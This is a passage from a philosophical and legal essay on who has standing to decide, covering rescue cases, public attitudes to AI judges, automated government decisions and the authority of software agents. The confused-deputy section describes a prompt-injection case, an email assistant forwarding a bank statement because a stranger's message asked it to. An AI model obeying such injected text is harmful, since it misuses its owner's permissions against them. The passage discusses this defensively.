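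He could also say that *v* grows with the stakes, since people care more about choosing a husband than about choosing lunch. If *v* were always at least 0.2*c*, not even a perfect adviser could take a decision from someone who is right 80 per cent of the time. But a man's say over his own boat would still depend on how often he was right, because a fisherman who was right only 70 per cent of the time would lose the decision to the neighbour, who would save 0.25*c*.

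Raz comes closest to accepting this arithmetic, although his independence condition excludes some matters from it. Estlund would ask what makes the neighbour boss. On the conferral view, the figures are a good reason for the fisherman to hand over the key, as people hand their car keys to a friend before they start drinking, but until he does, the neighbour has no more right than a stranger to lock up the boat. Defenders of personal sovereignty object to counting *c* at all, because the fisherman bears the cost himself and has accepted it, though their answer changes if he takes his grandchildren along. The view that some acts need a particular kind of agent hardly applies to boats, since anybody can decide whether to launch one, but it does imply that a private person could not sentence a burglar, however accurate their judgement.

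Bromwich and Millum's exception for minor interferences that prevent very grave harm is a middle position, but it differs from giving *v* a very high value. With a high *v*, every improvement in the neighbour's accuracy still brings him a little closer to being entitled to the key, even on the lake. If the fisherman's choices are instead protected with an exception for grave harm, the neighbour's accuracy makes no difference on the lake. On the coast, it might entitle him to hold the mooring rope for a minute while he passes on a storm warning, but not to run the man's fishing.

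### The unconscious stranger

Emergencies seem to show that people disregard standing when enough is at stake. A passer-by finds a cyclist unconscious in the road, bleeding heavily from one leg, and ties his scarf tightly around the leg. Nobody gave him permission, and it would be absurd for him to wait for it.

Perhaps the cyclist's standing over her own body still counts against what the passer-by did, but her life counts for more. People who override somebody's standing for a good reason usually owe that person something afterwards. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking, to get his daughter to hospital, owes the neighbour an explanation and the petrol he used. The passer-by doesn't seem to owe the cyclist even an apology. That isn't conclusive, because the passer-by's action benefited the cyclist, while taking the car didn't benefit the neighbour.

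A more serious difficulty arises when the cyclist wakes up. Suppose she understands that she may bleed to death and tells the passer-by to take the scarf off and leave her alone. She still needs help just as badly, and he knows just as much about bleeding. If her need outweighed her standing before, it should outweigh it now. Someone who favours weighing can reply that *v* was zero while she was unconscious, since she couldn't decide anything, and is now above zero again. But *c* is enormous because her life is at stake, so on this view he should still keep the scarf on.

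The law doesn't settle such cases by weighing the stakes and the difference in judgement. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against a doctor who gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness after learning of a card in her purse that refused it. He was liable even though he knew far more about medicine than she did, and the court accepted that he had acted competently and might well have saved her life. In practice, the passer-by has good reason to doubt that a woman who has lost so much blood can make a decision, and he may act on that doubt. But that is different from acting because he thinks he would decide better.

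Presumed consent accounts for her waking more easily, because a guess about what she wants has to give way once she can tell him. But predicted agreement is not enough in other cases. Williams could reasonably have expected Mohr to agree to the second operation, but if the disease could wait, he could also have let her wake up and asked. So a prediction helps only when nobody can ask the person, and anyone who relies on presumed consent has to explain why being unable to ask matters.

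The remaining possibility is that need itself gives a rescuer standing, as the case of the surgeon with an unconscious patient already suggested. This explains why the rescuer owes the cyclist no apology, but not why he has to stop when she wakes, since she still needs help. Once awake, she can decide about her own leg, which she has standing to do. Need seems to give a rescuer standing only while the person with standing to decide can't do so, and only for what can't wait until she can.

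English law takes roughly this form. In *Re F* (1989), a House of Lords case about sterilising a woman who could not consent to it, Lord Goff justified such treatment by necessity, which requires that it is not practicable to communicate with the person and that the treatment is what a reasonable person would give in her best interests. A surgeon whose patient is only temporarily unconscious should do no more than he reasonably must before she wakes. Lord Goff also excluded help that goes against the person's known wishes, if she was capable of forming them. The permission to help the cyclist depended on her being unable to speak for herself, so it ends when she can, even if her need hasn't changed.

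Lord Goff added that nobody may rely on necessity if a more appropriate person is available and willing to act. If a paramedic arrives, the passer-by should make way for her. Better judgement is enough to settle which of two people should help when the decision belongs to neither of them. It doesn't allow the paramedic to take the decision from the cyclist once the cyclist is fit to make it.

### Accurate machines

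If people objected to a decision-maker only because they doubted its competence, they would accept an accurate machine as readily as an equally accurate human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in two studies in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is refused bail, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision was made by either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's, and the gap was not clearly wider for the prison sentence than for the camera. In the second study, which gave 5,086 people only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

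Giving John a hearing and making the reasoning easy to follow each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points, whichever kind of judge he had. In the second study, an algorithm that offered both did no worse than a human who offered neither. The participants also didn't fully believe what the stories told them about accuracy. Chen and colleagues estimate that differences in perceived accuracy account for about 29 per cent of the gap, differences in perceived thoroughness for another 27 per cent, and whether John felt he had a voice for only 2 per cent. The researchers admit that these estimates depend on strong assumptions nobody can verify. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the objection to robot judges is a doubt about their competence, which a good enough record might remove.

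Involving a human closes the fairness gap faster. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a third arrangement, in which a human consults the algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this closed the gap even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

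A newer experiment comes close to measuring *v* against *c*. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to imagine applying for work. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the final decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether they offered features such as an appeal to a human. Having a human make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent (28.5 points).

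Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that a human decision is worth 20 extra wrongful rejections in every 100, because the figures are averages and don't give the rate at which anyone would trade one for the other. Their finding about appeals is more useful. The right to appeal raised a system's chances of being chosen by about 16 points, and the effect hardly changed as errors became more common. If applicants valued appeals only as a way of correcting mistakes, they should have valued them more when there were more mistakes to correct. The result suggests that people want some recourse for its own sake, although they may instead have doubted that appeals in an error-prone system would work. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals cost nothing.

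People often prefer human decisions, but not always. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four. Many said that humans understand context and can consider things that can't be put into numbers. But *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports two experiments in which people were as likely to defer to an AI as to a human judge. The AI and the human judge disagreed in these cases, which may have changed how people compared them. The researchers also suggest that people value objectivity in criminal trials and expect it from a machine.

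Speed can also win people over. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, 987 Americans compared a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a benefit claim with a program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more claimants. Those who answered from their own point of view found the program more acceptable the more time it saved.

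### What acceptance can show

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that someone exercises it rightfully. He points out that social media made publishing and organising much easier, yet many users still asked why a few companies should set the rules. People who think a court is fair are more likely to obey the law, but their belief doesn't determine whether the court has standing.

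The people who gave the ratings were often not the people whose acceptance would matter. Those who read about John Smith's bail hearing could judge it, but they had no standing to accept a robot judge on his behalf. On the conferral view, citizens could authorise machine judges through a legislature. A high survey score might help to persuade the legislature, but it would not itself authorise machine judges.

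Ratings also respond to things that have little to do with who may decide. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a display that showed predicted support for a policy next to the personal experiences of the people affected. Among 181 participants, using it increased the perceived legitimacy of decisions that went against their own stated preferences. The display may have helped them understand their opponents, which is worthwhile, but it didn't give anyone a larger share in the decision. The three experiments in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people judged an AI's verdict partly by whether it matched their moral and political values, but a litigant's standing to object to a judge can't depend on whether onlookers like the verdict.

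In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the description stressed how efficient the AI was, participants trusted the government more but felt they had less control. A survey measuring only trust would have missed this loss of control. Widespread acceptance can also be mistaken. In nineteenth-century England, most people probably thought it proper for a husband to control his wife's property, but their agreement didn't make her earnings rightfully his to spend.

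A better experiment could still settle part of the dispute. Researchers could show participants a machine's record until they believed it, make them subject to its decisions, and ask separately how fair each decision was and whether it was the machine's to take. They could then raise the machine's accuracy and the stakes. If people stopped objecting once they trusted the record, that would support the sceptic's view that complaints about standing are really doubts about competence. If many kept objecting to a machine they believed was perfect, the sceptic would be wrong about what they meant. Other studies could test whether the fisherman would do just as well with advice, or whether the neighbour would judge as carefully once he had the key.

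None of this would tell the passer-by what to do when the cyclist refuses his help. Two people could agree on her chance of survival, on how clearly she is thinking and even on whether she would thank him in a year's time, and still disagree about whether he may tie the scarf again. They disagree about whether her refusal means he may no longer count the harm to her as a reason to act. Measuring the harm cannot settle that, and neither can counting how many people would take his side.

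## Whether an institution can pass its decisions to a machine

A public library lets a program cancel overdue fines of up to £20 for readers who write in with a good excuse. One night, when nobody is at work, the program cancels a £12 fine. If the reader no longer owes the money, somebody seems to have decided that she needn't pay, but it isn't obvious who.

One answer is that the library decided, using the program as an instrument. A librarian who works out a fine on a calculator still sets the fine herself. Another answer is that the program decided, as a delegate with a limited licence. It would then resemble Tom, the baker's assistant, and would exceed its permission if it cancelled a fine of £25. Some people also hold that an institution can't pass certain decisions to a machine on any terms. Many would say this about taking a child away from her parents, though few would about library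 fines.

The choice between these answers matters most when a program does something nobody at the institution wanted. It may then determine whether the institution has to stand by the result or can say that it never decided anything.

### A letter its sender had not read

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerns a taxpayer who owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Celantano, the officer who handled the request, had the legal power to grant it but wrongly thought he needed a senior colleague's approval for anything over A$75,000. By Celantano's account, Pintarich was to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Celantano keyed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that went out before he had read it. According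 to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the whole debt. Two still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

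The third judge, Kerr, would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the office's normal practices and whether the outside world would take the letter for a decision. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a correct letter and then signed a mistyped version without checking it, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also warned that a test that requires a human mental process might soon be out of date, because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal, according to *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018).

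Both sides in the case treated the computer as an instrument, and nobody suggested that it had cancelled the interest itself. They disagreed about when an official has to stand by what his instrument produces. Kerr's answer resembles the rule of apparent authority, and it seems better here because Pintarich couldn't know what Celantano was thinking. The majority's test also raises a problem for systems that run without an officer. If every decision needed a human mental process, the library's reader would still owe £12. The majority accepted that their test might not apply to every issue.

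### Statutes that let computers decide

A legislature can avoid this problem by giving legal effect to what a computer does. Under the British *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer may take a benefit decision on behalf of the Secretary of State, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The Act also covers computers that contractors run. Australia has a similar provision, which its benefits agency, Services Australia, lists in its guide to the law.

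The British Act lists the computer alongside the officer, as if it were another delegate. But the officer is responsible for operating the computer, not for considering each claim, and the law still gives the decision to the minister. Someone who sees the computer as an instrument can therefore accept the Act too, reading it as a rule that the computer's results count even when nobody has reached a conclusion about the case.

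The British benefits department has been reluctant to say that it uses this permission. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department stressed that it automated only rules-based steps and not decisions. JUSTICE found that automation was nevertheless causing significant errors in many cases. A step is different from a decision, but it can settle one. If a program wrongly records that a claimant's savings are above the legal limit, the officer who applies the limit has nothing left to decide.

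Permission to use a computer doesn't remove the other limits on an official. The barristers' magazine Counsel warns that a lack of human oversight may amount to unlawful delegation. It may also unlawfully fetter an official's discretion, which means applying a fixed rule where the law requires the official to consider the individual case.

### Robodebt

From the mid-2010s until 2019, the Australian government used a partly automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared people's annual income in tax records with what they had told the benefits agency. If someone didn't explain a difference, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and demand repayment on that basis. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the government gradually removed human review of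 the notices, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), a Federal Court judgement approving a settlement, Justice Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had claimed them from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The scheme miscalculated many debts. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so produces a debt she doesn't owe. More detailed pay records would have corrected this.

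Its legal fault was different. Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averages. Even if a man had earned the same amount every fortnight, so that averaging gave the right figure, the agency would have had no evidence that he owed the money when it demanded it. A clerk who did the same calculation by hand would also have had no right to demand payment.

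Australian law let computers take benefit decisions, but a computer could receive only the powers that the agency had, and the agency had no power to raise debts the way Robodebt did. Robodebt therefore isn't a case of officials giving a machine a decision that only a human may take.

### Scores that settle the matter

A machine can also take over a decision that a person still signs. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to score how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the scores when they choose whom to lend to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the bank's independent decision. The court disagreed and held that the score counts as a decision if the bank "draws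 strongly" on it, according to the National Law Review. The law firm TLT explains that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court also feared that people would lose protection if only the bank counted as deciding.

The Australian majority held that a letter that looked like a decision wasn't one, because no officer had reached a conclusion in their own mind. The European judges treated a score as a decision because of its effect, although the agency that produced it denied having made one. The rulings are compatible because the Australian court had to say whether an official had used a power, while the European court had to say who owed duties to the applicant. The European ruling shows that a bank can keep the standing to make a decision while leaving the deciding to someone else, since the court didn't hold that SCHUFA was entitled to choose a bank's customers.

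At the time of the ruling, Article 22 prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as consent and necessity for a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the rule in Britain. It generally lets organisations automate such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token signature doesn't exempt it from the rules.

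### A licence to renew prescriptions

Utah is testing what is almost literally a bounded licence. A system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The list of permitted drugs has more than 170 entries, including atorvastatin for high cholesterol, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and the blood thinner apixaban.

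| Limit | What the agreement allows | A request outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | Drugs on the list, which excludes controlled substances | Renewing an opioid |
| Act | Renewing a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Raising the dose |
| Person | A Utah resident with a verified prescription | Renewing a prescription for someone in Nevada |
| Time | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more | Renewing after the agreement has ended |

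The system first checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and a prescription database. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month. The system therefore starts out as something like the doctor's instrument and becomes more like a delegate as the review comes later and covers fewer renewals.

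The first stage can't reveal much about rare mistakes. If the system made no dangerous error in 250 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, because at that rate it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 250 safely (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean record over all 1,250 patients would lower this limit to about 0.24 per cent.

Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and patients keep their usual legal remedies against the company. The company must also protect the state regulators who signed the agreement from claims arising out of its work. The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the system handles, if she has no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, a renewal could therefore go out under the name of a doctor who hasn't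 yet looked at it. The permission belongs to Doctronic, which may authorise renewals "using its artificial intelligence technology", so in law the system is the company's means of using that permission.

The trial was still in its first stage after about three months of live operation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where doctors disagreed with the system. Outside testers found possible weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

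On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the trial's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to patients' existing medical records.

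The board presumably knew more about medicine than the officials who refused its request, but the decision belonged to the officials. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, told Fierce Healthcare that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the legal lines between what different people may do in medicine. If he is right, the doctors' objection is about where the state should draw the line, and they can make it without claiming the authority to draw it themselves.

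### Decisions that must stay human

Engin and colleagues think a government can't legitimately pass some decisions to a machine, however well the machine performs. They call these decisions the *non-delegable core*, a term two of them introduced in 2025. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these, a human must be present in the act of deciding, not just supervise from a distance or review the results.

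The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never take certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue instead that public power needs somebody who bears responsibility for using it, and whom others can punish, remove or overrule, so the chain of authorisation must end in a human. If one AI system reviews another, the chain gets longer but still doesn't reach anyone who can bear responsibility. They accept that a program may be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. In their view, this improves what the system does but doesn't provide anyone to answer for it.

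The argument shows that somebody must answer for a decision, but not that this person must be present when it is made. Engin and colleagues themselves say that ministers traditionally bore responsibility for every decision their officials took, and a minister can't have been present for most of these. Engin and colleagues could reply that a human official was present each time. But they say their case doesn't depend on human judgement being better, so they need another reason why the official's presence matters if the minister answers for the decision anyway.

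They also discuss harms that appear only when many decisions are taken together. Removing one post from a social network rarely matters much, but millions of removals can narrow what a society can discuss. For these harms, they ask for an institution that monitors the whole pattern and can correct it, rather than a human in every decision. If monitoring can provide accountability for a million small decisions, it might also provide it for some larger ones.

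Another objection is that people have already decided when they write the rules a program follows. Engin and colleagues answer that rule-writers can't foresee the cases that belong to the core. This answer is convincing for child protection, where families differ in ways no rule anticipates. It is less convincing for a fixed £100 penalty for a late tax return. That penalty is coercive, but a legislature can specify it completely. Either an official must be present for every such penalty, or the core is narrower than their list implies. Engin and colleagues leave the core's boundaries in particular fields to later work.

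### Signing without deciding

Even where a human must take part, she may only sign off on the machine's decision. Engin and colleagues think this is increasingly common in automated decisions about bail, immigration and welfare, and that better machines will make the problem worse. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to second-guess and the greater the pressure to defer to it. A rule that requires human presence could then produce signatures that reassure the public but change nothing, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

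How often a doctor agrees with the machine, which is one of the measures Utah uses, is a poor guide to whether the doctor is checking its recommendations. Suppose a system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100. A doctor who signs everything agrees with it 100 per cent of the time. A careful doctor who catches three quarters of its errors, and never overrules it when it is right, agrees 98.5 per cent of the time. A better test would be to plant 100 wrong recommendations and stop any that the doctor approved before they reached a pharmacy. The careful doctor would reject about 75, and the other would reject none. Utah's doctors have disagreed with the system in some cases, so they aren't all signing everything, but those disagreements don't show how many errors they miss.

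The same arithmetic complicates the SCHUFA test. A bank that follows the score in almost all cases may have stopped checking the scores, or it may have checked each one and found it sound. The difference may not matter for the applicant's legal protection, since the score determines the result either way, but it does matter for whether the bank's employee has decided anything. To decide, she needs the time, information and permission to reach a different answer.

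### Whether a machine must be able to answer for what it does

Engineers can record what a program does and inspect how it works, and a court can overrule the result. But it is doubtful that anyone can punish a program, or that a program can take responsibility. If standing requires the ability to take responsibility, no present program has standing, whatever a statute or contract provides.

People don't need the ability in order to have standing over their own affairs. On Bromwich and Millum's view, Medhi, the man with dementia, can permit a nurse to take his blood even though he can't take responsibility for the risks of a drug trial. But he has that standing because the blood is his. The library's program has no such connection to a reader's fine, so any standing it has must be over other people's affairs.

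Some humans who decide other people's affairs don't have to answer for their decisions either. English jurors give no reasons, and nobody may punish them for an honest verdict. But jurors are able to answer for their verdicts, and are exempt so that they stay independent. An appeal court can also correct many of their mistakes. The example supports the modest conclusion that an agent can decide for others without personally answering for the decision if someone else can correct it and an institution answers for the whole procedure.

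A program could meet that condition, but only as one link in a chain. The baker or the mill may be able to recover the loss from Tom if he exceeds his permission, but the library can't recover £5 from its program if the program cancels a £25 fine. Somebody else has to bear the loss from a machine's mistake, as Pintarich did in Australia and as Doctronic may have to in Utah. It is therefore more accurate to say that the institution has the standing and the program exercises it, even where a statute describes the computer as taking the decision.

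Companies are a possible counterexample, because they aren't human yet answer for their acts by paying damages. A legislature could give a program its own fund to pay damages from. That would compensate the people the program harmed, but a company also has directors who can explain its conduct, change it and lose their jobs over it. Unless somebody had the same role for the program, nobody would have to defend its decisions.

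Abiri suggests that an institution can publish the principles its system follows, send people short letters with reasons and give them a way to have the decision reconsidered, even when nobody can explain each output. The library could easily do this for a reader whose excuse the program rejected. A benefits agency would find it much harder if none of its staff understood why the program had stopped someone's payments.

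## Who settles where an agent's permission ends

The library's program may cancel a fine of up to £20 if the reader has a good excuse. Anyone can check the amount, but deciding whether an excuse is good takes judgement. If the program decides, it also settles how far its own permission extends. A program that accepts every excuse can in practice cancel every small fine. The library could send doubtful excuses to a librarian, but the program would still have to decide which ones were doubtful.

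### Courts that rule on their own jurisdiction

Courts have a similar problem. Suppose a contract bearing two companies' signatures sends any dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge they choose together. In a dispute, one company claims that somebody forged its signature. The arbitrator's power comes from the contract, so if the signature is forged, he has no power to decide anything, apparently including whether it is forged.

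The usual solution is to let the arbitrator rule on his own jurisdiction anyway. Lawyers call this doctrine *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, from the German, where *Kompetenz* here means legal power rather than ability. The United Nations' model law on commercial arbitration adopts it, so a tribunal may rule on its own jurisdiction even when a party denies that there is a valid agreement. Otherwise either party could halt the arbitration just by objecting. American courts accept the doctrine where the parties have given the tribunal this power, so the first question is whether they did.

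If an arbitrator's rulings on his own jurisdiction were final, nothing would limit his power. He could find that a stranger had signed an agreement, order her to pay a debt, and tell her that only he could decide her objection. The doctrine that arbitrators may rule on their own jurisdiction is workable because it only lets them rule first. Under the model law, if a tribunal rules at the outset that it has jurisdiction, a party has 30 days to ask a court to decide the point.

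English judges have upheld this kind of review even where a statute seemed to exclude it. In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968), a commission was sharing out compensation for British property that Egypt had seized. It rejected a company's claim because the property had since passed to an Egyptian organisation. The statute barred court challenges to the commission's determinations. The House of Lords held that the new owner's nationality was irrelevant when the original owner was claiming. The commission had gone outside its powers by relying on it, so the bar did not protect its decision.

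The highest courts are an apparent exception, since no other court reviews their rulings on their own jurisdiction. But a legislature can change the statute, the court depends on officials to carry out its judgement, and later judges can overrule it. These checks are slower and less certain than an appeal, and a supreme court can sometimes exceed its powers for years. That is a reason to treat its final say as a risk the legal system accepts because somebody has to rule last, and not as a model for anyone with less authority.

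Some limits depend on facts. Suppose a council may compulsorily buy any land that isn't part of a park. It buys a meadow, and the owner says the meadow belongs to the park next door. The council's power depends on what lawyers call a *jurisdictional fact*, one that must exist before an official can use a power. The High Court of Australia has described it as a criterion whose satisfaction "enlivens the power of the decision-maker". If the meadow is part of the park, the council had no power to buy it, however careful its enquiries were, so a court will look at the evidence for itself.

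The legislature could instead let the council buy land whenever it is *satisfied* that the land is not part of a park. The council's permission then depends on its opinion, and a court will normally ask only whether the council actually held that opinion and had sensible grounds for it. Anyone who instructs a program has the same choice. If a shop tells its program to refund orders that arrived damaged, a refund for an undamaged vase is outside the program's permission. The same refund may be a mistake within its permission if the shop told it to refund orders that it judges to have arrived damaged. The second instruction is easier for the program to follow, but it gives the shop fewer grounds for complaint.

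### Being able to do something on a computer

When a program tries to delete a file, the computer checks whether the program has access and then allows or blocks the deletion. Programmers also call this access "permission", but it is only the ability to delete the file. A hotel cleaner's key opens every room on her floor, but she still may not go in to read a guest's letters. Most acts on a computer also don't misfire in Austin's sense, because they take effect even when they are unauthorized, as when a program with access deletes a file it had no authority to delete.

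Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that ability and permission vary independently. A model that reasons well may have no permission to act, while a weak one may be given passwords that let it do a great deal. A test can show that a model picks the right tool without showing that anyone authorised it to use that tool. In their review of work up to August 2026, the evidence that agents could reach more systems was much better than the evidence that anyone could reliably check the agents' authorisation or repair their mistakes.

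When formal permission is too broad, people usually have other restraints. Shajari gives the example of an employee who is able and formally permitted to take an action, but holds back because it needs a colleague's approval or would breach a professional duty. Supervisors, professional training and the fear of losing one's job all encourage this restraint. A software agent has no career to protect, and a company can't assume that it will notice an exceptional case. The company may then find that its access rules were much looser than its staff's behaviour had suggested.

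Engineers try to narrow the gap with the principle of *least privilege*, giving a program only the access its task requires. A program that sorts invoices has to read the invoice folder, but not delete anything or open the staff's medical records. Bucci and colleagues consider excess access the most common way people fail to limit a delegate. In an office run by people, somebody often notices the excess and corrects it.

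The principle is harder to apply to broad tasks. An assistant that organises a holiday may need its owner's calendar, email and credit card, and nobody can list in advance every use it should make of them. Limited grants can also combine. An agent might be allowed to read a company's customer list for one job and to email outsiders for another. Neither grant permits it to send the list to outsiders, but with both it is able to. Bucci and colleagues therefore want systems to check an agent's total access as well as each grant. They also warn against forbidding agents to pass on any of their access, because people then share passwords, which give the helper more access than its part of the task requires.

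### The confused deputy

An office's printing program can read every folder, because someone may want to print from any of them. A trainee who can't open the payroll folder asks the program to print the list of salaries, and it does. The program was allowed to read the list, but only to print it for people entitled to see it. Computer scientists call a program a *confused deputy* when someone gets it to use, on their behalf, permissions they don't have.

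Least privilege doesn't prevent this, since the program does need to read every folder. The remedy is to check the permissions of the person who is asking as well. If *P* is the set of files that the program may read and *R* is the set that the requester may read, the program should print only the files in both sets:

*P* ∩ *R*

The payroll clerk still gets the salaries and the trainee doesn't. As in a chain of delegation, the trainee can't use the program to get something that nobody has permitted him to have.

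This remedy depends on the program correctly identifying who is making the request. An assistant that reads its owner's email may, for example, find a message asking it to forward last month's bank statement. The sender has no standing to instruct the assistant, but his instructions reach it as text, just as the owner's do. If the assistant obeys, it may pass every access check, because it is using its owner's permissions. Bucci and colleagues treat this as a new form of the confused deputy, in which a valid permission is used for an invalid act. Intersecting the two sets can't help if the assistant puts the wrong person's permissions in *R*.

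### Ability, role and permitted acts

Several proposals from 2026 try to distinguish an agent's ability from its role and from the acts it may perform. An example in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), taken from earlier work on organisational policies, helps to compare them. A company's treasurer may pay invoices but needs the head of department's consent for any above $500. Suppose an AI agent takes over the treasurer's job and an invoice for $800 arrives.

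Zhu and Cai would attribute the ability to pay to a whole system that includes the model, the software around it and the bank account it can reach. The company is the delegator, and the permitted acts range from giving advice to acting with approval to acting alone. The $800 payment requires approval. Zhu and Cai separately consider people who are affected by the agent but never delegated anything to it, such as a supplier whose invoice it wrongly rejects. These people need to know what happened and have ways to contest it and obtain a remedy.

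Shajari focuses more on changes over time. The $500 rule would be part of the principal's ceiling, and each change in the agent's permission below that ceiling gets a new version number. If the agent approves a $400 invoice under version 41 and version 42 takes effect while the payment is queued, a separate check at payment rejects it, and the agent has to seek approval again. Checking only when the agent made its decision would let the old approval through.

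Shariff, an independent researcher, worries that the written limit may differ from the one people follow. Shariff's framework ties each permission to an actor, an action, an object, a context and a chain of justification. These have to agree across the staff's real roles, the company's vocabulary, its written procedures, its software and the outside world. For example, the head of department may have stopped reading requests years ago, and the treasurer may have been paying $800 invoices alone. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between documented and actual practice, but hasn't yet tested the method.

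Such a score could show the company that it has a problem, but not which side is right. Years of silence from the head may amount to permission, or the treasurer may have been breaking the rule. An agent that learned the job from past payments would treat both cases alike. Someone entitled to set the limit has to say which it is, preferably before the agent starts work.

### The shopper and the shop

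In the invoice example, one company can settle where the agent's permission ends because both the money and the rule belong to it. But many acts need permission from two parties. For example, a gym member can lend a friend her locker key, but the friend also needs the gym's permission to come in.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a real person. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts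 "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Later that month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put her order on hold.

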